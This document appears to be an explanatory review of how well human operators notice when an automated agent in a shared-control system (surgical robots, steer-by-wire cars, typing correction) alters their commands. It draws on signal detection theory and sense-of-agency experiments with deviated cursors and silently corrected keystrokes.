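# Whether operators can detect when an automated agent alters their commands in shared control

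## How an agent changes a command and how a person could notice

In shared control, a person (the operator) and an automated controller (the agent) both shape the command that a machine carries out. In some surgical robots, the surgeon moves a tool and software filters out the tremor, so the tip follows a smoother path than the surgeon's hand. When a sound engineer turns a singer's microphone up by 6 decibels, an automatic level control may cut the increase to 3 to keep the loudspeakers from howling. An alteration is any difference the agent makes between the command given and the command carried out.

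*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Cimolino and Graham, 2022) surveys 55 shared control systems in digital games, cars, creative tools, mobility aids, remotely operated robots and surgery. Operators in all of these fields have the same difficulty, which is that they never see the unaltered result. A surgeon sees where the instrument's tip went, but not where it would have gone without the agent. To notice an alteration, operators have to compare the result with what they expected, so a good deal depends on how precise that expectation is.

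In *Haptic shared control*, Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011) traced persistent trouble between people and automation to the person misunderstanding the automation or the automation misinterpreting the person. Both happen when the automation wrongly alters a command and the operator doesn't notice.

### Four kinds of alteration

In blending, the machine carries out a weighted average of two commands. Write u_h for the operator's command, u_a for the agent's, and α for the agent's share, a number between 0 and 1. The machine then carries out

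u = (1 − α)u_h + αu_a

The operator has full control when α = 0, and the agent does when α = 1. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) described this rule as a de facto standard among researchers who plan paths for wheelchairs and other shared machines. Because the two weights add up to one, researchers have only one number to choose, and much of the research consists of new ways to choose it.

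Subtracting the operator's command from both sides gives the alteration:

u − u_h = α(u_a − u_h)

The alteration equals the agent's share of control, α, multiplied by its disagreement with the operator. If the two want the same thing, the alteration is zero whether α is 0.1 or 0.9, and an operator who reports no alteration is correct. Judging how far a system alters commands therefore requires knowing not only α but also how often the two disagree, and by how much.

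The rule for setting α therefore affects how visible the agent is, even when it was designed for another purpose. In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025), α rises with the robot's confidence that it has guessed what the user wants, up to a ceiling of 0.8. The alteration is then largest when the robot is confident and the user wants something else. *BlenDAgger* (2026), in which a person steps in to correct a learned robot policy, instead increases the person's share when the two commands point in different directions, when the policy is uncertain, or when the person pushes hard on the controls. α therefore falls as disagreement rises, which should limit the product of the two. *BlenDAgger* also smooths α over time so that the person can react to the changing share. This presumably also stops the machine's behaviour from jumping when the agent comes in, and a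 jump is about the easiest change for an operator to notice.

Scaling multiplies the operator's command by a fixed factor, so the alteration grows with the size of the command, whereas in blending it grows with the size of the disagreement between operator and agent. Filtering removes a component of the command, such as tremor. Blocking lets some commands through and drops others. In Wen, Yamashita and Asama's *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (2015), participants steered a moving dot towards a target with the left and right keys. When the dot was already heading within 90 degrees of the target, the program ignored any key press that would have turned it away. Replacement substitutes the agent's command for the operator's. Cimolino and Graham describe a powered wheelchair whose agent turns right along the pavement when the user steers forward into traffic, and a shooting game,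 *Gekku Aim*, in which the software overrides the player's aim at the last moment and points at the closest opponent.

| Kind | Command carried out | Alteration | No alteration when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blending | (1 − α)u_h + αu_a | α(u_a − u_h) | the two agree, or α = 0 |
| Scaling by k | k·u_h | (k − 1)u_h | the operator commands zero, or k = 1 |
| Filtering | u_h less one component | minus that component | the command lacks that component |
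| Blocking | 0, or u_h if let through | −u_h, or 0 | the agent lets the command through |
| Replacement | u_a | u_a − u_h | the two agree |

Scaling down, blocking and replacement are all special cases of blending. Scaling down is blending with an agent that always commands zero, blocking is the same with α = 1, and replacement is α = 1 with some other command from the agent. Blending tends to alter commands slightly for a long time, while blocking stops them completely for a moment and leaves those before and after unchanged.

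What the operator can notice also depends on where in the machine the agent acts. *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles Theory and Applications* (2020) separates haptic guidance, in which the agent applies force to a control that connects mechanically to the vehicle, from input mixing, in which the agent adds its own signal downstream of the control. In *Indirect Shared Control of Highly Automated Vehicles for Cooperative Driving*, Li, Li and colleagues (2017) explain the difference for steering. Under haptic control, the driver and a motor turn the same wheel, and the driver can feel the motor and resist it by stiffening the arms. In a steer-by-wire car, which has no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels, software can transform the driver's steering angle "behind the scenes". The steering wheel stays where the driver put it, so the driver can detect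 a change only from the car's motion.

Visual evidence arrives late. Abbink (2014) puts the visual feedback loop at more than 200 milliseconds in *Shared Control*, a set of lecture slides. Li and colleagues mention that removing the physical contact may spare drivers some discomfort. Doing so would also remove the fastest sign that an agent is at work.

### Noticing, attributing and explaining

"Did the operator notice?" combines several questions. The engineer at the concert may notice that the singer is quieter than expected. Detection in the strict sense means noticing only that something came between the command and its result. Attribution means correctly identifying the cause, since the singer may instead have stepped back from the microphone, or the engineer may have moved the fader less than intended. Saying what the agent changed (it lowered the level by 3 decibels) is a further step,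 and saying why (the loudspeakers were about to howl) is another.

Someone can succeed at an early step and fail at all the later ones. Someone can also appear to succeed at a later step without succeeding at the earlier ones. For example, an operator who knows that an agent is present and blames it for every disappointing result will seem very good at attribution if the test includes only altered commands, but bad at it if the test also includes unaltered ones.

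People can be wrong in both directions about whether they caused a result. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) reviews experiments by Sato and Yasuda in which participants tended to disown the results of their own actions when those results did not match their expectations, and to claim results that something else had produced when those results did. In shared control, operators seem likely to make the second mistake more often, claiming the agent's work as their own, because designers build most agents to produce what the operator wants.

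These distinctions also matter for human oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people can intervene in an automated system only if they understand enough to recognise when they need to act and have enough control to do so. Their example is a radiologist checking software that flags bleeding on brain scans. The radiologist can compare the flag with the scan, but an operator in shared control lacks that separation because the output being checked includes the operator's own command.

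### Measuring detection

The number of alterations an operator catches is misleading on its own, because an operator who calls every command altered catches them all. In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) criticize vigilance research on these grounds, since experimenters have often reported only how many rare targets people caught. They recommend signal detection theory, which scores answers to altered and unaltered commands separately. Reporting an altered command as altered is a hit, and staying silent about it is a miss. Reporting an unaltered command as altered is a false alarm, and staying silent about it is a correct rejection.

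Behind the scoring is a simple picture of the observer. Each command leaves the operator with some amount of evidence that something is off. The amount varies from one occasion to the next for all sorts of reasons, and it is higher on average after a real alteration. The operator reports an alteration whenever the evidence passes a threshold, the response criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations of the noise. *Mistaking imagination for reality*, a study of imagery and perception, gives the usual formulas, in which H is the hit rate, FA the false-alarm rate, and z the function that converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve:

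d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(FA)]

A value of c near zero means that the observer leans neither way, and a positive value means that the observer is reluctant to report a change. The unit of c is the standard deviation of the noise. *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models* points out that fixing this standard deviation at 1 is an arbitrary convention. For a physical quantity such as speed, one can convert back to the real units.

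In an example with invented numbers, a surgeon commands an instrument to move at 10 mm/s, the agent commands 6 mm/s, and α is 0.5. The instrument moves at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8 mm/s, which is 2 mm/s slower than the surgeon commanded. If the surgeon's comparison of the tip's expected and actual speeds has noise with a standard deviation of 2 mm/s, then d′ = 2/2 = 1. An unbiased surgeon sets the criterion halfway, at a shortfall of 1 mm/s, and will detect about 69% of altered movements but also judge about 31% of unaltered movements to be altered.

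If a second task doubles the surgeon's noise to 4 mm/s, d′ drops to 0.5 even though the agent does exactly what it did before. Hits fall to about 60% and false alarms rise to about 40%, compared with 50% of each from guessing.

α is a poor guide to whether the operator could notice the change, because the size of the change also depends on how far apart the two commands are. In the same example, if the agent had commanded 9.5 mm/s, a share of 0.8 would have slowed the instrument by only 0.4 mm/s, for a d′ of 0.2. An agent that commanded a full stop would need a share of only 0.2 to produce the original gap of 2 mm/s.

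False-alarm rates also help distinguish a loss of sensitivity from greater caution. Suppose hits fall from 69% to 50%. If false alarms fall from 31% to 16% at the same time, sensitivity (d′) is still about 1 and the operator has only become more reluctant to report alterations. If false alarms stay at 31%, sensitivity has halved. A study that reports only hits cannot distinguish these cases. The problem is worse when alterations are rare. Skinner and Giesbrecht point out that when observers hardly ever raise a false alarm, the rate has no room to fall, so growing caution looks the same as declining sensitivity.

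Some tests measure an ability related to detection. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people steer a robot arm to a can twice, with either the same α both times or two different values, and asked which attempt had more assistance. Correct answers outnumbered wrong ones when the two values differed by 0.2 or more. At a difference of 0.1, most participants called the two attempts equal. These results give a rough idea of how small a difference people can notice, but the participants had already practised with a dial that set α and knew to expect assistance. The test therefore doesn't show whether an unprimed operator would notice any help at all.

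### Where the evidence comes from

Most of the theory about noticing comes from research on the sense of agency. *Sense of agency in health and disease* (Moore and Fletcher, 2012) defines this as a person's feeling of producing and steering their own actions and, through them, affecting events around them. People can have this feeling about something they did not cause and lack it about something they did. So a high control rating, a person's score for how far something felt under their control, does not show that the agent left the command alone, and a low rating does not show that the person detected an alteration, since a sluggish machine can feel uncontrolled even without an agent.

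The comparator model is the oldest of the current accounts. When the brain sends a motor command, it keeps a copy (the efference copy), uses it to predict the sensory feedback, and compares that prediction with the actual feedback. If the two match, the person experiences the event as their own doing. A mismatch, called the prediction error, marks the event as coming from outside and weakens the sense of agency. Applied to shared control, the model suggests a simple way to detect the agent. An operator who predicts 10 mm/s but perceives 8 mm/s could attribute the 2 mm/s difference to the agent.

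Collier and colleagues measured the alteration as the angle between the direction the user commanded and the direction the robot arm took, because the joystick set the speed and the blend set only the direction. They assumed that users expect the arm to follow the joystick whatever α is. If so, the prediction error should grow with the angle. Attempts with larger average angles tended to get lower agency scores, but they also tended to have higher values of α, so participants may have been responding to other aspects of strong assistance.

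The comparator faces several objections as a full explanation. Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss (2013), in *The experience of agency*, cite an experiment in which participants kept their arms still while another person's hands appeared where their own would be. When participants heard each movement announced beforehand, they reported a sense of control over the other person's hands. They had sent no motor command, so there was no copy of one to compare. *Commentary on Synofzik, Vosgerau and Newen* (2009) replied to an earlier version of the critique by arguing that one of the patients cited against the comparator, G.L., supports it.

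Christensen and Grünbaum (2018) raise a different objection in *Sense of Agency for Movements*. They argue that the comparator model grew out of experiments on the direct sensory consequences of moving one's body, whereas the standard agency experiments test control over events in the environment, and that researchers have neglected this difference. It matters a good deal for shared control with input mixing, because the surgeon's hand moves exactly as intended and all the bodily feedback from it matches the prediction. The mismatch appears only on a screen, where predictions are presumably less precise.

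Moore and Fletcher's alternative is cue integration. On this view the sense of agency is an estimate that the brain assembles from several cues, such as the motor prediction, the feel of the limb, the visible result, and what the person believes about the situation. More reliable cues get more weight. They borrow the mathematics from perception, where the best weight for a cue is its reliability (one over its variance) divided by the summed reliability of all the cues:

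W_i = (1/σ_i²) / Σ_j (1/σ_j²)

People who judge an object's size by sight and touch together roughly follow this rule. They rely mostly on sight, but shift towards touch when an experimenter blurs the image. In a hypothetical case where the motor prediction and the visible outcome are equally noisy, each gets a weight of 0.5. If the noise in the motor prediction doubles, its variance quadruples, so its weight drops to 0.2 and the outcome's rises to 0.8. An operator with these weights would rely mostly on how well things turned out to judge whether the action was their own.

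Prior belief also affects the sense of agency, through Bayes' rule. Many researchers measure agency indirectly through temporal binding, the shortening of the perceived time between an action and its effect. In one experiment that Moore and Fletcher review, participants who believed that their own key press had caused a tone showed more temporal binding than those who believed that a confederate had caused it. Telling an operator that the agent is switched on could likewise change how the operator experiences an unaltered command.

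The evidence for cue integration is weaker than its popularity might suggest. Moore and Fletcher call their evidence indirect and say that better evidence would come from varying the reliability of two agency cues independently. They also concede that the formula assumes the cues are independent of one another, which is not always true. Some of the evidence also relies on temporal binding, which Synofzik and colleagues warn against treating as a marker of agency. They cite studies suggesting that binding reflects a perceived causal link between two events, regardless of who caused them.

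Synofzik and colleagues also hold that people weigh cues, but they divide the sense of agency into two steps. The first is a feeling of agency, an automatic sense that an event was or was not one's own doing. The second is a judgement of agency, a belief about who caused the event, which starts from the feeling and also draws on background knowledge, context and social expectations. They think the comparator may partly explain the feeling but does not explain the judgement.

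The distinction between feeling and judgement fits shared control fairly well. A sound engineer may have a vague but correct sense that the desk is not responding properly, then wrongly blame the room. Another may feel nothing odd but still say that the level control made the change, having read the manual. A questionnaire given after the task mostly captures judgements. If feeling and judgement can differ in this way, operators in a study may fail to report alterations that they did register at some lower level.

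### Why help hides itself

The agent described so far slowed down a surgeon who wanted to go faster. Most agents are meant to remove errors, and their changes leave different evidence for a person to notice.

Suppose an operator wants 10 mm/s but their hand slips and sends 12. The agent commands 10, with α = 0.5 as before, so the machine moves at 11 mm/s. The agent has altered the command by 1 mm/s. The operator expected 10, so the agent has also reduced their surprise, the difference between expected and actual speed, from 2 mm/s to 1. In general, if the slip is e and the agent aims at the true goal, the alteration has size αe and the remaining surprise is (1 − α)e. As α rises towards 1, the alteration grows to e and the surprise shrinks to zero. An operator who took surprise as the sign of interference would report the agent more often when it was idle than when it was altering commands,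 and would score a negative d′.

The argument assumes that the operator expects the goal and not the slip. In engineering descriptions of motor control, the brain makes more than one comparison. *A new comparator account of auditory verbal hallucinations* describes three comparators, which work on the person's desired, predicted and actual states. *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way during Human-Human vs. Human-Machine Interactions*, a review, describes how comparing the desired and actual states drives correction by showing whether the movement is on target. An agent that reduces error brings the actual state closer to the desired one, so this comparison gives the operator no reason to notice the agent. Only the comparison between predicted and actual states can reveal it, and only if the prediction includes the slip.

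Whether an operator can notice a correction will depend on where the error arose. Tremor that enters at the muscle is presumably missing from the brain's copy of the command, so the operator doesn't expect a shaky path that the smooth one would contradict. An operator who presses the wrong key did send that command, and could in principle predict the wrong turn and notice that it didn't happen. Even so, at the longer delays, Wen and colleagues' participants rated their control higher when the computer dropped their wrong key presses, which suggests that a good result can outweigh the absence of the predicted one.

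Finally, a person could detect the agent by noticing that they are performing better than they could alone. A surgeon who knows how much her hands shake could infer that a filter is on if the instrument moves without that tremor. She would need a fairly accurate record of her unassisted performance and enough attempts to rule out a good day. Someone who has only used the machine with the agent on has no such record.

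### Delay, load and repetition

Delay should make alterations harder to detect. The operator has to hold a prediction until the result arrives, and in continuous work, such as steering, they issue new commands before seeing the results of the old ones. Wen and colleagues argue that people can then predict the feedback only roughly, and rely on performance instead to judge how much control they have. In the worked example, this corresponds to more noise. But delay is also a mismatch, because the result doesn't appear when the operator expects it. It should therefore lower control ratings and raise false alarms even when the agent does nothing. Researchers who counted only reports that "something was wrong" might mistakenly conclude that delay had made people better at detecting alterations.

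The same limit applies to fast alterations. With a visual loop of 200 milliseconds, the surgeon's instrument in the example has fallen only 0.4 mm behind by the time the surgeon can begin to react. If the agent stops altering the command before then, the surgeon may have very little to see.

Cognitive load, the total demand that the task and any other tasks place on attention and working memory, should also make alterations harder to notice by adding noise to the operator's prediction, perception of the result, or both. If cue integration is right, load that adds more noise to the prediction than to the perceived outcome also makes operators rely more on the outcome, so a busy operator whose work is going well becomes especially likely to mistake the agent's contribution for their own. Alternatively, load may leave sensitivity unchanged and make people less willing to report alterations,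 in which case false alarms would fall along with hits.

The theory makes two opposite predictions about repetition. If each altered movement provides independent evidence, the noise in the average of n movements shrinks by a factor of √n, and d′ grows by the same factor. The surgeon with a d′ of 1 for one movement would reach 2 after four movements, which for an unbiased observer means a hit rate of about 84% and a false-alarm rate of about 16%. Under the load that halved d′, reaching the same level would take sixteen movements. Operators should therefore eventually detect small alterations, provided that the alterations stay in the same direction and the operator's expectation doesn't change.

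An operator's expectation of how the machine will respond may well change with experience. Li and colleagues assumed in their driver model that the driver learns the controller's blending rule and uses it in his predictions. They tested the model in simulation, so it is not evidence of what real drivers do, although they cite experiments that observed drivers adapting to haptic assistance. Collier and colleagues assume the opposite, that users keep expecting the machine to do what they commanded whatever α is, in which case repetition reveals the agent. But if Li and colleagues are right, the altered response becomes simply how the machine handles, and the prediction error fades while the alteration continues. A consistent alteration should be easier to learn than an irregular one, so agents that act the same way every time may be the hardest to notice in the long run.

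Adaptation can even increase the alteration. Suppose the surgeon still wants 10 mm/s but has unconsciously learned to push harder, commanding 14 mm/s. Blended equally with the agent's 6 mm/s, this command produces exactly 10 mm/s. The surgeon gets the expected speed and has no surprise to report, but the gap between the commanded and actual speeds has doubled from 2 to 4 mm/s. If someone then switched the agent off without warning, the instrument would move at 14 mm/s when the surgeon expected 10. With the original noise, that difference gives a d′ of 2, so the surgeon would probably report interference on the first unaltered movement, and the experimenter would have to score the report as a false alarm.

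## Experiments that alter movements and keystrokes

Since the early 1960s, psychologists have altered what people see of their own movements and tested whether those people noticed. Most wanted to find out how much people know about their own actions, but their experiments resemble input mixing in shared control because a computer changes the signal between the person's hand and the screen.

### Deviated hand paths

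In *Limited conscious monitoring of motor-performance in normal subjects* (Fourneret and Jeannerod, 1998), 13 people traced lines straight ahead of them on a graphics tablet. A mirror hid the hand and showed a computer-drawn line in its place. On some trials, the computer tilted that line to the left or right by 2, 5, 7 or 10 degrees. To make it look straight, participants had to steer the hand to the opposite side, which they consistently did. If the line were 20 centimetres long, fully correcting a 10-degree tilt would take the hand about 3.5 centimetres away from straight ahead.

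After each trial, the experimenters asked which way the hand had moved. Participants grossly underestimated how far it had veered, and nine of the 13 also got the direction wrong. In a second session they answered by drawing the direction with their eyes closed and again did poorly, so difficulty putting the movement into words could not fully explain their errors.

This experiment asked participants about their hand, so their answers don't show how large a deviation had to be before they noticed that something had altered the line. Later papers nevertheless often cite it as evidence that people don't notice small deviations. Someone can misjudge their own movement and still know that the display is wrong. In *Body ownership increases the interference between observed and executed movements*, participants in virtual reality were told to draw straight lines while a virtual body drew ellipses.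 They knew about the manipulation, yet said afterwards that they had drawn straight lines, when their hands had drifted into ellipses.

Other experimenters asked participants after every trial whether the movement on the screen matched their own. Kannape, Barré and colleagues did this with people walking in virtual reality (*Cognitive Loading Affects Motor Awareness and Movement Kinematics but Not Locomotor Trajectories*, 2014). Participants accepted 95.7% of unaltered trials as their own movement and only 6% of trials with a 30-degree deviation. The threshold, the deviation they accepted half the time, averaged 14.7 degrees.

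Fasola, Betka and colleagues (2026), in *Motor equivalence in motor awareness*, analysed data from 20 people who moved a cursor to a target with a joystick or by leaning with the whole body. The computer deviated the cursor by 7.5, 15, 22.5 or 30 degrees on about three-quarters of the trials. All participants steered against the deviations. The average detection threshold was 22.0 degrees for leaning and 26.8 degrees for the hand, well above the 6.5 to 15 degrees that Fasola and colleagues give for earlier experiments. The hand average is fairly rough, because it is close to the largest deviation tested and thresholds varied a lot between people (the standard deviation was 12.3 degrees).

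*Motor awareness and dissociable levels of action representation* reports a tracking experiment in which participants did not distinguish a 20-degree rotation from no rotation, although it changed their paths and increased their errors. They noticed a 60-degree rotation.

People also notice a mismatch more easily than they blame it on someone else. Limerick and colleagues describe a joystick experiment by Farrer and colleagues in which people attributed the cursor's movement to another agent only once the deviation exceeded 50 degrees. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but over a wide range of deviations, operators may be able to tell that the machine is off course without suspecting an agent. They may blame themselves instead. Fasola and colleagues mention earlier participants who were unaware of altered feedback and blamed their poor performance on a lack of ability.

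### A dot that outruns the pen

Knoblich and Kircher (2004), in *Deceiving oneself about being in control*, changed speed instead of direction. They ran four drawing experiments and recorded people's compensating movements and reports of noticing at the same time. *The wild ways of conscious will*, a later review, describes the circle-drawing task. Participants, who could not see their hand, used a stylus to move a dot around a circle on a screen, passing 12 o'clock in time with a regular tone. On the fourth lap, the computer made the dot move faster than the stylus. Participants were supposed to lift the stylus as soon as they noticed a difference, but they did not notice one until the dot's speed had risen by about 50%.

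If the dot travels 1.5 times as far as the pen, it draws a circle 1.5 times as wide. To keep the visible circle the same size, the person must move the pen in a circle with two-thirds of the original radius, which is a large change to make without noticing.

The smallest change in speed that people noticed was proportional to their original drawing speed, so someone drawing twice as fast would need about twice the change to notice it. Knoblich and Kircher took this as evidence that noticing depends on a system that combines visual and motor information, which is consistent with the comparator model. Changes that distorted the shape of the drawing were easier to notice. In shared control, operators may therefore find it harder to notice an agent that slows a movement along its intended path than one that bends the path.

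Kloss and Kunde (2026), in *Agents’ awareness of visuo-motor incongruency determines changes in haptic sensitivity*, replicated the circle task twice, with 49 and 34 people in the main analyses. They told participants to expect changes and had them practise with a dot that moved twice as far as the pen. In the main task, the changes enlarged the dot's movement by 20% to 72.5%, and participants pressed a key with the other hand when they noticed a change. At least four in five trials contained one. Participants noticed larger changes more often and sooner. They also reported a change on 7% of unaltered trials in the first experiment and 6% in the second.

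Kloss and Kunde then looked only at changes of 35% to 57.5% that participants had missed. At every size in that range, participants made smaller circles with their hands once the change began. In the second experiment, participants had to keep the dot inside a track, which made them compensate more, and the result was the same. In both experiments, participants compensated more when they noticed the change.

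Kloss and Kunde also applied faint vibrations to the drawing hand. Participants detected these better after noticing a change in the dot than after missing one (d′ was 1.43 versus 1.14 in the first experiment, and 1.64 versus 1.32 in the second). When they had missed the change, their sensitivity to the vibrations did not differ reliably from that on unaltered trials. People seem to start attending to the hand only once they know something is wrong. This puts operators at a disadvantage, because most of the evidence in these tasks comes from the hand.

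The larger the change that participants had missed, the smaller the circles they drew at the start of the next trial, when the dot again matched the pen. In the tracking experiment with 20-degree and 60-degree rotations, however, removing the rotation partway through a movement left an after-effect only for the 60-degree rotation, which people had noticed. So it isn't clear how often an unnoticed alteration keeps affecting the operator's movements after it ends.

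### Silent corrections at the keyboard

Rotations and speed changes make the person's task harder, but a program that the psychologists Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump tested in 2010 could also help. According to Science News' *The fingers don’t lie*, they recruited people who typed with all their fingers at more than 40 words a minute and over 90% accuracy. The program put common typing errors, such as "swaet" for "sweat", into about 6% of the words on the screen. It also silently corrected about 45% of the typists' own errors.

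The experimenters compared what typists said about their errors with how fast they typed. Typists tend to slow down briefly after an error, which gives a measure of noticing that doesn't depend on what they say. *Typing Style and the Use of Different Sources of Information during Typing* summarizes the results, which produce the following pattern:

| What the fingers typed | What the screen showed | Did typing slow down? | What typists tended to report |
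|---|---|---|---|
| Correct word | Correct word | No | No error |
| Error | Error | Yes | An error |
| Correct word | Error inserted by the program | No | An error |
| Error | Word corrected by the program | Yes | No error |

Typing speed followed the fingers, while reports followed the screen. A later experiment by Snyder and colleagues also found no slowing after inserted errors.

Some part of the typist's motor system must have registered whether the keystrokes were right. Typists could have identified every alteration by comparing that information with the screen. If they slowed down but the word on the screen was correct, the program had fixed their error, and if they kept typing at full speed but the word was wrong, the program had introduced the error. They evidently didn't make this comparison reliably. Slowing down is a response to one's own error, not to the program, so it would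 be wrong to say that their motor systems had detected the alteration.

The silently corrected words are the closest match in these experiments to a helpful agent's changes. The typist wants "sweat", types something else, and gets "sweat" anyway. Typists usually took credit for the correct word, which fits the previous section's argument that people don't notice help because a good result leaves them nothing to explain. But they also took the blame for inserted errors, so a good result can't be the whole explanation. Typists rely on the screen more than any other source to check for errors, which works in ordinary typing because the screen normally shows what they typed.

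In *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks*, Pinet and Nozari (2022) studied nearly 15,000 errors by 145 people typing single words from dictation, and concluded that the typists corrected some of them subconsciously. A typist who makes an error and then sees the correct word could therefore reasonably assume that they had fixed it without noticing. Similarly, speakers in *Auditory feedback of one's own voice is used for high-level semantic monitoring* often accepted a substituted word in their own voice as what they had said.

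### Asking once and asking every time

Logan and Crump also questioned their typists at the end. According to National Geographic's *Two ways of spotting mistakes while typing*, they first asked vaguely whether the typists had noticed anything about their errors, then asked directly whether they had noticed that the computer might have corrected some of them. Even then, about 20% had noticed nothing unusual.

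It would be easy to conclude that the other 80% had detected the program. But one answer about a whole session combines many chances to notice. Suppose a typist catches only 5% of alterations and meets 40 of them. The chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

so 87% of such typists could honestly say yes at the end after missing nearly every alteration. Typists who met no alterations, but wrongly suspected one on 5% of 40 words, would say yes just as often. A single question at the end can therefore measure detection only if the experimenter also puts it to people whose typing the program left alone. The direct question has a further problem, which is that it tells people what they are supposed to have noticed. Some will reinterpret an odd moment in the light of it, and others will have forgotten the moment altogether.

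Asking participants after every trial avoids relying on memory and gives separate rates for altered and unaltered trials. But participants then know from the start that alterations occur, and looking for them becomes part of the task. Fourneret and Jeannerod's question about the hand reveals less about the alterations but measures something different. Knoblich and Kircher's instruction to lift the stylus lets people respond as soon as they notice an alteration, though someone with a weak suspicion may keep drawing.

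Expecting alterations also changes how much evidence people require. Suppose the noise in a participant's impression of a deviation has a standard deviation of 10 degrees, and all deviations go to the right. With a response criterion of k degrees, the probability that the participant reports a deviation of δ degrees is

P(report) = Φ((δ − k)/10)

where Φ converts a position on the normal curve into a proportion. This probability is one half when δ = k, so the 50% threshold is just the participant's criterion expressed in degrees. A cautious participant with k = 15 has a threshold of 15 degrees and raises false alarms on about 7% of unaltered trials. A suspicious one with k = 5 has a threshold of 5 degrees and raises them on about 31%. Both have a d′ of 1 for a 10-degree deviation. An experimenter who published only their thresholds would make the second look three times as perceptive.

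This makes thresholds from different experiments hard to compare without their false-alarm rates. In the walking experiment, participants rejected about 4% of unaltered trials, while Fasola and colleagues' joystick users rejected about 9%. The joystick users also had the higher threshold. Greater reluctance to report a mismatch would have raised their threshold but reduced their false alarms, so they were probably less sensitive. Perhaps people sense direction less precisely from a small joystick movement than from walking.

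The criterion should also depend on how common alterations are. For a participant who wants to give as many correct answers as possible, and who faces either no deviation or one of size δ, the best criterion is

k = δ/2 + (σ²/δ) × ln((1 − p)/p)

where p is the proportion of altered trials and σ the standard deviation of the noise. With δ and σ both 10 degrees, a participant who knows that three-quarters of trials are altered should set k at about −6. This catches about 95% of the alterations at the price of false alarms on about 73% of unaltered trials. If only one trial in 20 is altered, k rises to about 34 and the participant catches fewer than 1% of alterations. The participant's senses work equally well in both cases.

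Real participants don't follow this rule very closely. Kloss and Kunde's participants encountered changes on most trials but still raised few false alarms. One reason may be that they had to press a key to report a change, so doing nothing counted as a "no". Many of the changes were also large enough that guessing would have gained them little. With a false-alarm rate of 7%, a change that participants reported half the time had a d′ of about 1.5, so they were considerably more sensitive to it than a 50% detection rate suggests.

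Most of these experiments probably overestimate how often an operator at work would report an alteration of the same size. The operator is busy with the task, and nobody asks after each movement whether the machine followed the command. The experiments could instead underestimate reporting by an operator who has just read that an agent is active.

### From fixed distortions to agents

A rotated cursor stays rotated by the same angle throughout a trial, whatever the person does, so turning the hand 10 degrees to the left fully corrects a 10-degree rotation to the right. An agent in a blending system can keep pulling towards its own goal while the operator corrects. If the operator steers straight ahead and the agent, with half the control, steers 20 degrees to the right, the machine goes 10 degrees to the right. Turning the hand 10 degrees to the left removes only 5 degrees of this error,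 because only half of the operator's correction gets through, so the operator has to steer 20 degrees to the left to go straight. In general, correcting a visible error of v degrees takes a hand movement of v/(1 − α) degrees, where α is the agent's share of control. A persistent agent that opposes the operator should therefore leave more evidence in the operator's hand movements than a fixed distortion that initially looks the same on the screen, and the thresholds above may overstate how much opposition would escape notice.

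These experiments may also understate how much alteration would go unnoticed when it helps the operator. In Fasola and colleagues' experiment, the targets lay to the left or right of centre. Some deviations pushed the cursor outwards on the target's side, so people could correct by moving closer to straight ahead, which was easier. Participants noticed fewer of these than of deviations that forced them to reach further outwards. This fits the idea that people are less suspicious when the task goes well, although the computer wasn't trying to help and participants still had to correct the path. The easier movements were also more accurate, which left a smaller visible error at the target. The result therefore doesn't show whether people overlooked the alteration because it made the movement easier or because the visible error was smaller.

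Operators may notice some changes in an agent's share of control more easily than others of the same size. In *Categorical Perception of Control*, Wen, Shimazaki and colleagues (2020) measured how well 20 people could detect a 20% change in their control. Participants were more sensitive (higher d′) to changes that crossed a boundary between what they experienced as different categories of control than to changes within one category. If the same holds for blending, an agent could raise its share of control considerably while the operator still feels in charge, and then become noticeable after one more increase of the same size.

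Irregular alterations may change what an operator regards as normal, even though the operator can't learn to correct them as they could a constant rotation. In *Noisy visual feedback training impairs detection of self-generated movement error*, people who had practised reaching with noisy feedback afterwards accepted larger errors as their own. The practice errors were smaller than the test errors, and the practice did not measurably change reaching accuracy. An operator who has spent weeks with an agent that makes small, varied adjustments might similarly come to accept larger ones.

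Among these manipulations, only those made by Logan and Crump's program depended on what the typist had done. To correct a word, the program had to detect an error and have access to the word the typist was supposed to type, much as an assistive robot has to infer where its user wants to go. The errors it inserted had no such purpose. If an agent kept steering a robot arm away from one shelf, the operator should eventually notice the pattern through repetition. Random rotations leave no such pattern, so experiments that use them can't measure how soon an operator would find one.

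## Experiments with hidden computer assistance

A rotated cursor hinders people, but in another group of experiments, the computer was given the participants' goal and helped them reach it. Participants often felt more in control with this help, even while the computer was overruling them. It is less clear whether they noticed the help, because most experimenters asked only how much control they felt.

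### Ignored key presses

Wen and colleagues asked 17 participants to steer a dot into a small square in a corner of the screen as quickly as possible. The dot kept moving at 124 millimetres a second, and each tap of a key turned it by 10 degrees after a delay of 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. At the longest delay, the dot travelled about 87 millimetres before a tap took effect, more than a quarter of the straight route to the target. Oversteering is easy under these conditions. On a random half of the trials, a program assisted participants by ignoring key presses that would have turned the dot away from its target, including those that would have turned it too far.

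Each participant completed ten trials with assistance and ten without at each delay. After every trial, they rated how much control they felt they had over the dot, from 1 to 9.

| Delay | Commands ignored on assisted trials | Performance with assistance | Control rating with assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 31.5% | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| 400 ms | 43.5% | Better | Higher |
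| 700 ms | 50.4% | Better | Higher |

At the two longer delays, participants felt more in control with assistance, even though the dot did not follow about half of their commands. The effect was modest. Within each participant, the correlation between assistance and control rating averaged 0.14, compared with −0.38 for delay.

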